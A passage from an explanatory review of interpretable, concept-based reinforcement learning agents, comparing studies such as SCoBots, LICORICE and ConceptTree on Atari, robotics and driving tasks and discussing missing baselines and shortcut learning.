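| Pong | −20.7 | 16.4 | 17.2 | −2% |
| Seaquest | 68 | 837 | 1,055 | −28% |
| Skiing | −17,098 | −23,004 | −23,004 | undefined |
| Tennis | −23.8 | −0.9 | 2.4 | −14% |

The formula isn't meaningful for Skiing, because both trained agents do worse than random play. It also exaggerates differences when the black box has learned little, as in Kangaroo. The same researchers' black box scored 13,297 on an older version of that game, compared with 790 on the newer one. The two versions aren't directly comparable, because the newer one sometimes repeats the agent's previous action. The older setup also limited the size of individual rewards during training, which may have made learning easier. Still, the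 black box could probably have scored much higher on the newer version.

The SCoBots also had the advantage of receiving almost perfect object positions from the game's memory, while the black box had to find the objects in the pixels. The comparison therefore leaves out most of the detection error that a complete bottleneck would make. To test the effect of such errors, Delfosse and colleagues hid objects 5% of the time and shifted their positions by a few pixels. Agents with a neural network in place of the decision tree did noticeably worse only in Kangaroo. Real detectors may make errors that are harder to handle, and the researchers acknowledge that replacing the memory readings with learned detectors at test time lowers performance. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2024) addresses this problem with SCoBots that learn to extract the objects themselves.

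The choice of f matters too. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the relations, the decision trees did worse in six of the nine games, while the neural networks did worse in only one. A network can compute a distance from two positions, but each branch of these trees compares a single number with a threshold. As in classification, a weak f can make the concepts look less complete than they are.

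### The wrong cue in Pong

Both agents had learned to rely on the wrong object in Pong, but their scores did not show it. When the researchers read the SCoBots' decision tree, they found that it moved the agent's paddle according to the opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball. The game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball with a small delay, so their vertical positions have a correlation of 0.996.

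Delfosse and colleagues then made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. The SCoBots and the black box both fell to about the level of random play. Maps of the pixels that influenced the black box had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked sensible but didn't reveal the problem. Readable concepts also let the researchers fix the problem in the SCoBots by removing the opponent from the concept list and retraining. The new SCoBots could play with or without a visible opponent. They scored 17.5 in the ordinary game, so removing the cue didn't hurt performance there.

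The bottleneck made the shortcut visible but didn't prevent the agent from learning it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) found the same limitation when it tested agents with object-based inputs on altered Atari games. These agents coped better with changes in appearance, but still relied on shortcuts when the game's behaviour changed.

Delfosse and colleagues also gave some agents extra rewards, whose effects should be excluded when measuring the gap. In Skiing, rewards for approaching the flags and for speed helped raise the SCoBots' score from −23,004 to −6,530. The black box didn't receive these rewards, so the improvement isn't evidence of the bottleneck's effect.

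### Learning concepts from a few hundred labelled states

Training g to predict concepts from pixels requires labelled images. *LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2024) reduces the number of labels needed by alternating between two steps. The current policy collects new states, some of which an annotator labels to improve g, and then the method freezes g and trains f with PPO. Because neighbouring frames are nearly identical, the method keeps only a random sample of them. It also trains several concept predictors, and the annotator labels the states where they disagree most.

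The experiments used five environments, with five training runs in each. In PixelCartPole the agent balances a pole, in DoorKey it fetches a key and opens a door, and in DynamicObstacles it avoids moving balls. The other two environments are Atari games, one of which is Pong. The next table gives the return as a percentage of what PPO achieved with the true concepts, measured from −21 in Pong and from zero elsewhere. Each labelled state comes with a value for every concept.

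| Environment | Concepts | Labelled states | Labelling only the first states (%) | LICORICE (%) | LICORICE with GPT-4o labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCartPole | 4 | 500 | 23 | 100 | 6 |
| DoorKey | 12 | 300 | 46 | 99 | 83 |
| DynamicObstacles | 11 | 300 | 79 | 99 | 88 |
| Boxing | 8 | 3,000 | 87 | 100 | 22 |
| Pong | 7 | 5,000 | 98 | 100 | 13 |

With accurate labels, LICORICE loses almost no performance by predicting the concepts from pixels. A jointly trained policy with no limit on labels did about equally well but used between 1 and 15 million. In PixelCartPole, using the whole label budget on the first 500 states gave only 23% of the possible return, which shows the harm of training the concept predictor g only on an early policy's experience. A single round of labelling reached just 53% even with the method's other improvements, though one round was enough in DoorKey.

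A concept policy can also do well when many of its predicted concept values are wrong. In Pong, a policy with 1,000 labels achieved 99% of the possible return, although 65% of the predicted values were wrong. These concepts have between 88 and 704 possible values, and a ball position off by one pixel counts as wrong. Most of the mistakes were probably too small to matter.

The final column shows results with labels from the vision-language model GPT-4o instead of the accurate labels. GPT-4o's labels worked fairly well on the small grids of DoorKey and DynamicObstacles and badly elsewhere. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, so these results don't show how well current models would label the same images.

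### Concepts without velocity or timing

A single picture of a tilted pole doesn't show whether the pole is falling or swinging back up. The two situations require different actions, but a policy whose concepts include only positions can't distinguish them. The concept list is incomplete for choosing actions, even if it describes everything visible in the picture.

Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a bound on the lost return. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, with rewards t steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^t$. Among states that share the same concept values, let ε be the largest difference in Q for any action. If V\* is the best possible return from a state and V_c the return of the best concept policy, then

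$$V^*(s) - V_c(s) \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

If states with the same concepts always have the same action values, ε is zero and using concepts doesn't reduce the agent's return. Otherwise the bound is often too loose to be useful. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the return can't exceed 100, but an ε of 0.01 gives a bound of 200.

The researchers use the principle behind the bound to choose concepts that separate states with different action values. With true concept values, their method beat random choice and two other selection rules in four of five environments. The environments included two Atari games and a simulation of insulin dosing. Each experiment used six training runs.

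In CartPole, the policy needed both enough concepts and sufficiently accurate ones. On a scale from 0 to 100, its return was at most 38 with two concepts, regardless of their accuracy, and at most 43 with concepts that were 85% accurate, regardless of their number. Three concepts with 95% accuracy gave a return of 77. An accuracy of 85% is realistic because the trained concept predictor achieved it in CartPole, where velocities were hard to predict. In the other environments with images, the predictor was at least 95% accurate.

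In Pong, even 95% accuracy was not enough for a near-optimal return, which seems to contradict the LICORICE result. The kind of mistake may explain the difference. Raman and colleagues use yes-or-no concepts, such as whether the paddle is above a certain height, and a wrong answer can place an object on the wrong side of the screen, which does more harm than a coordinate that is off by a few pixels.

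Ye and colleagues also attribute GPT-4o's failure in PixelCartPole to errors in velocity. Although the model received four consecutive frames, its mean squared error was 0.31 for the cart's velocity and 0.63 for the pole's angular velocity, compared with 0.01 for the pole's angle. But the angle labels were also inaccurate, since a mean squared error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.1 radians, and the episode ends if the pole tilts more than 0.21 radians. The policy might therefore have failed even with better velocity labels.

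Researchers can add information about timing by including positions from two frames, as Ye and colleagues do in Boxing, or by making velocity a separate concept. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) raises the wider question of what should count as a concept for an agent, since most researchers assume that concepts are easy to perceive and are in a single layer.

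### Residual paths in a game of tag

A residual path is a side channel added to a policy. *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) tested one in a game where a team of robots defends a location against attackers. The defenders receive the positions, velocities and orientations of all the robots, so they don't have to interpret images.

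The strict bottleneck uses five kinds of concept: whether an opponent is in range, the attackers' strategy, which attacker to pursue, and the relative orientation and position of each attacker. The model with a residual path uses only the first three. The table gives the defenders' win rates in simulation. The main results are averages over two training runs.

| Robots per team | No concepts (%) | Strict, all concepts (%) | Strict, three concepts (%) | Three concepts and residual path (%) |
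|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19 | 83 | 23 | 51 |
| 3 | 16 | 74 | 27 | 55 |
| 5 | 31 | 78 | – | 32 |

With two or three robots per team, the residual path about doubled the win rate of the model with three concepts, but the results were unstable, with standard deviations above 30 points. The path could have carried the missing orientations and positions, but it didn't reliably do so after training, and explicit concept labels worked much better.

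The strict bottleneck outscored the model without concepts by 47 to 64 points. This lead is a poor measure of what the bottleneck contributes, because only the bottleneck received concept labels and the paper has no multitask control. The paper also gives no win rate for random play, so the normalised gap can't be calculated.

The lead disappeared when the researchers transferred the two-robot policies to real robots. Over 20 games, the model without concepts won seven, the strict bottleneck five and the residual model two. Differences of this size could easily be due to chance. The model without concepts had learned to drive in circles while constantly trying to tag, a crude strategy that doesn't depend on what the attackers do.

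When a computer program supplied the correct concepts throughout, the strict bottleneck won 19 of the 20 games and the residual model won none. The program couldn't correct information that passed through the residual path, and the residual model had no orientation or position concepts to correct. Those concepts mattered most in the study's other tests.

### Robots and driving since 2025

Recent work relies more on language and vision models to supply the concepts. *ConceptTree* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for a robot that stores food, heats bread, prepares a cola and brews coffee. A language model lists concepts such as "bread inside microwave", and a vision-language model labels each one true or false in the training images. A small layer on a frozen image network learns to predict these labels, and a decision tree then chooses the next skill, such as closing the microwave.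 The system learns from an expert's choices instead of rewards, and it doesn't need the vision-language model after training.

Wen and colleagues measure the completion rate, the share of an episode's decisions that the system gets right before its first mistake. The black-box baseline is a vision-language model that chooses skills directly from the image and the task description. The table gives averages over five runs, with and without information from the previous step.

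| Task | Direct model (%) | Direct model with previous step (%) | ConceptTree (%) | ConceptTree with previous step (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storing food | 42.5 | 43.1 | 95.6 | 94.9 |
| Heating bread | 40.0 | 68.0 | 35.7 | 84.6 |
| Cola | 21.3 | 19.6 | 78.4 | 95.1 |
| Coffee | 5.1 | 5.5 | 22.6 | 37.1 |

Adding the previous step's concepts raised the completion rate for heating bread by 49 points. The robot uses some skills more than once in this task, so a single image may not show which stage it has reached. The extra information didn't help with storing food, which follows a fixed sequence where the next step is usually clear from each image.

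With the previous step included, ConceptTree leads the direct model by 17 to 76 points, but ConceptTree learned from the expert's decisions, while the direct model worked from a description. The measure may also favour ConceptTree, because it counts any departure from the expert's sequence as a mistake, even if another order would work. A matched baseline would be an unconstrained network trained on the same demonstrations, using the same frozen image features.

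One of the paper's examples shows that readable concepts can still be hard to interpret. The robot tried to open the microwave instead of closing it because its score for "bread inside microwave" was 0.555 and the tree required more than 0.578. A person would probably read 0.555 as a weak "yes", but the tree treated it as "no". Setting the score to 1 corrected the decision.

Training for reward can also change what a concept means. *GRAIL* (2026) learns spatial concepts for Atari games, guided by rough definitions from a language model. In Kangaroo, its concept "left of ladder" came to respond mainly when the player was both left of the ladder and level with the relevant platform. This helps with climbing but is narrower than the name suggests. The paper describes a trade-off between earning more reward and keeping concepts faithful to their names, much like the choice of λ in a jointly trained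 classifier.

Concepts can help an agent even without a bottleneck. *CDE* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy to reconstruct visual concepts from a vision-language model as a side task, and uses its reconstruction accuracy to guide exploration. Errors in the concepts do less damage because the policy doesn't act on them alone. A robot arm trained this way succeeded in 80% of attempts at a real task. A similar agent could serve as the multitask control in bottleneck studies.

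*Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) looks for concepts inside an existing end-to-end driving model instead of forcing the model's decisions through them. It found that correlations without a sensible causal basis often affect the model's predictions. This helps developers find faults, as the decision tree did in Pong, but it doesn't measure how much a bottleneck would reduce driving performance. Measuring that would require two cars, one with a bottleneck and one without, to drive the same routes, because a small steering error can lead to situations that never occur in recorded drives.

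### Where the matched baseline is missing

The studies give their policies concepts of different quality and compare them with different references, so their results measure different parts of the gap.

| Study | Source of the concept values | Reference | What the comparison leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delfosse and colleagues | Game memory | Black box trained on pixels | Most detection errors |
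| Ye and colleagues | Predicted from pixels | Policy given true concepts | Information missing from the concepts |
| Raman and colleagues | True state or predicted from pixels | Lowest and highest returns | A black box |
| Zabounidis and colleagues | Predicted from positions and motion | Network without concept labels | The benefit of the extra labels |
| Wen and colleagues | Predicted from images, with machine-made training labels | Vision-language model asked directly | A black box trained on the same demonstrations |

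A baseline borrowed from another study gives an unreliable estimate of the gap, because the result depends on which black box is used. In Boxing, Ye and colleagues' policy with true concepts scored 86.05, and LICORICE matched it. Delfosse and colleagues' black box scored 90.3 on the newer version of the game and 99.5 on the older one, so the normalised gap would be 5% or 14%. In Pong, the same method gives −12% or about zero. In both games, the choice of black box changes the result by roughly ten percentage points, which is more than LICORICE lost by predicting the concepts from pixels.
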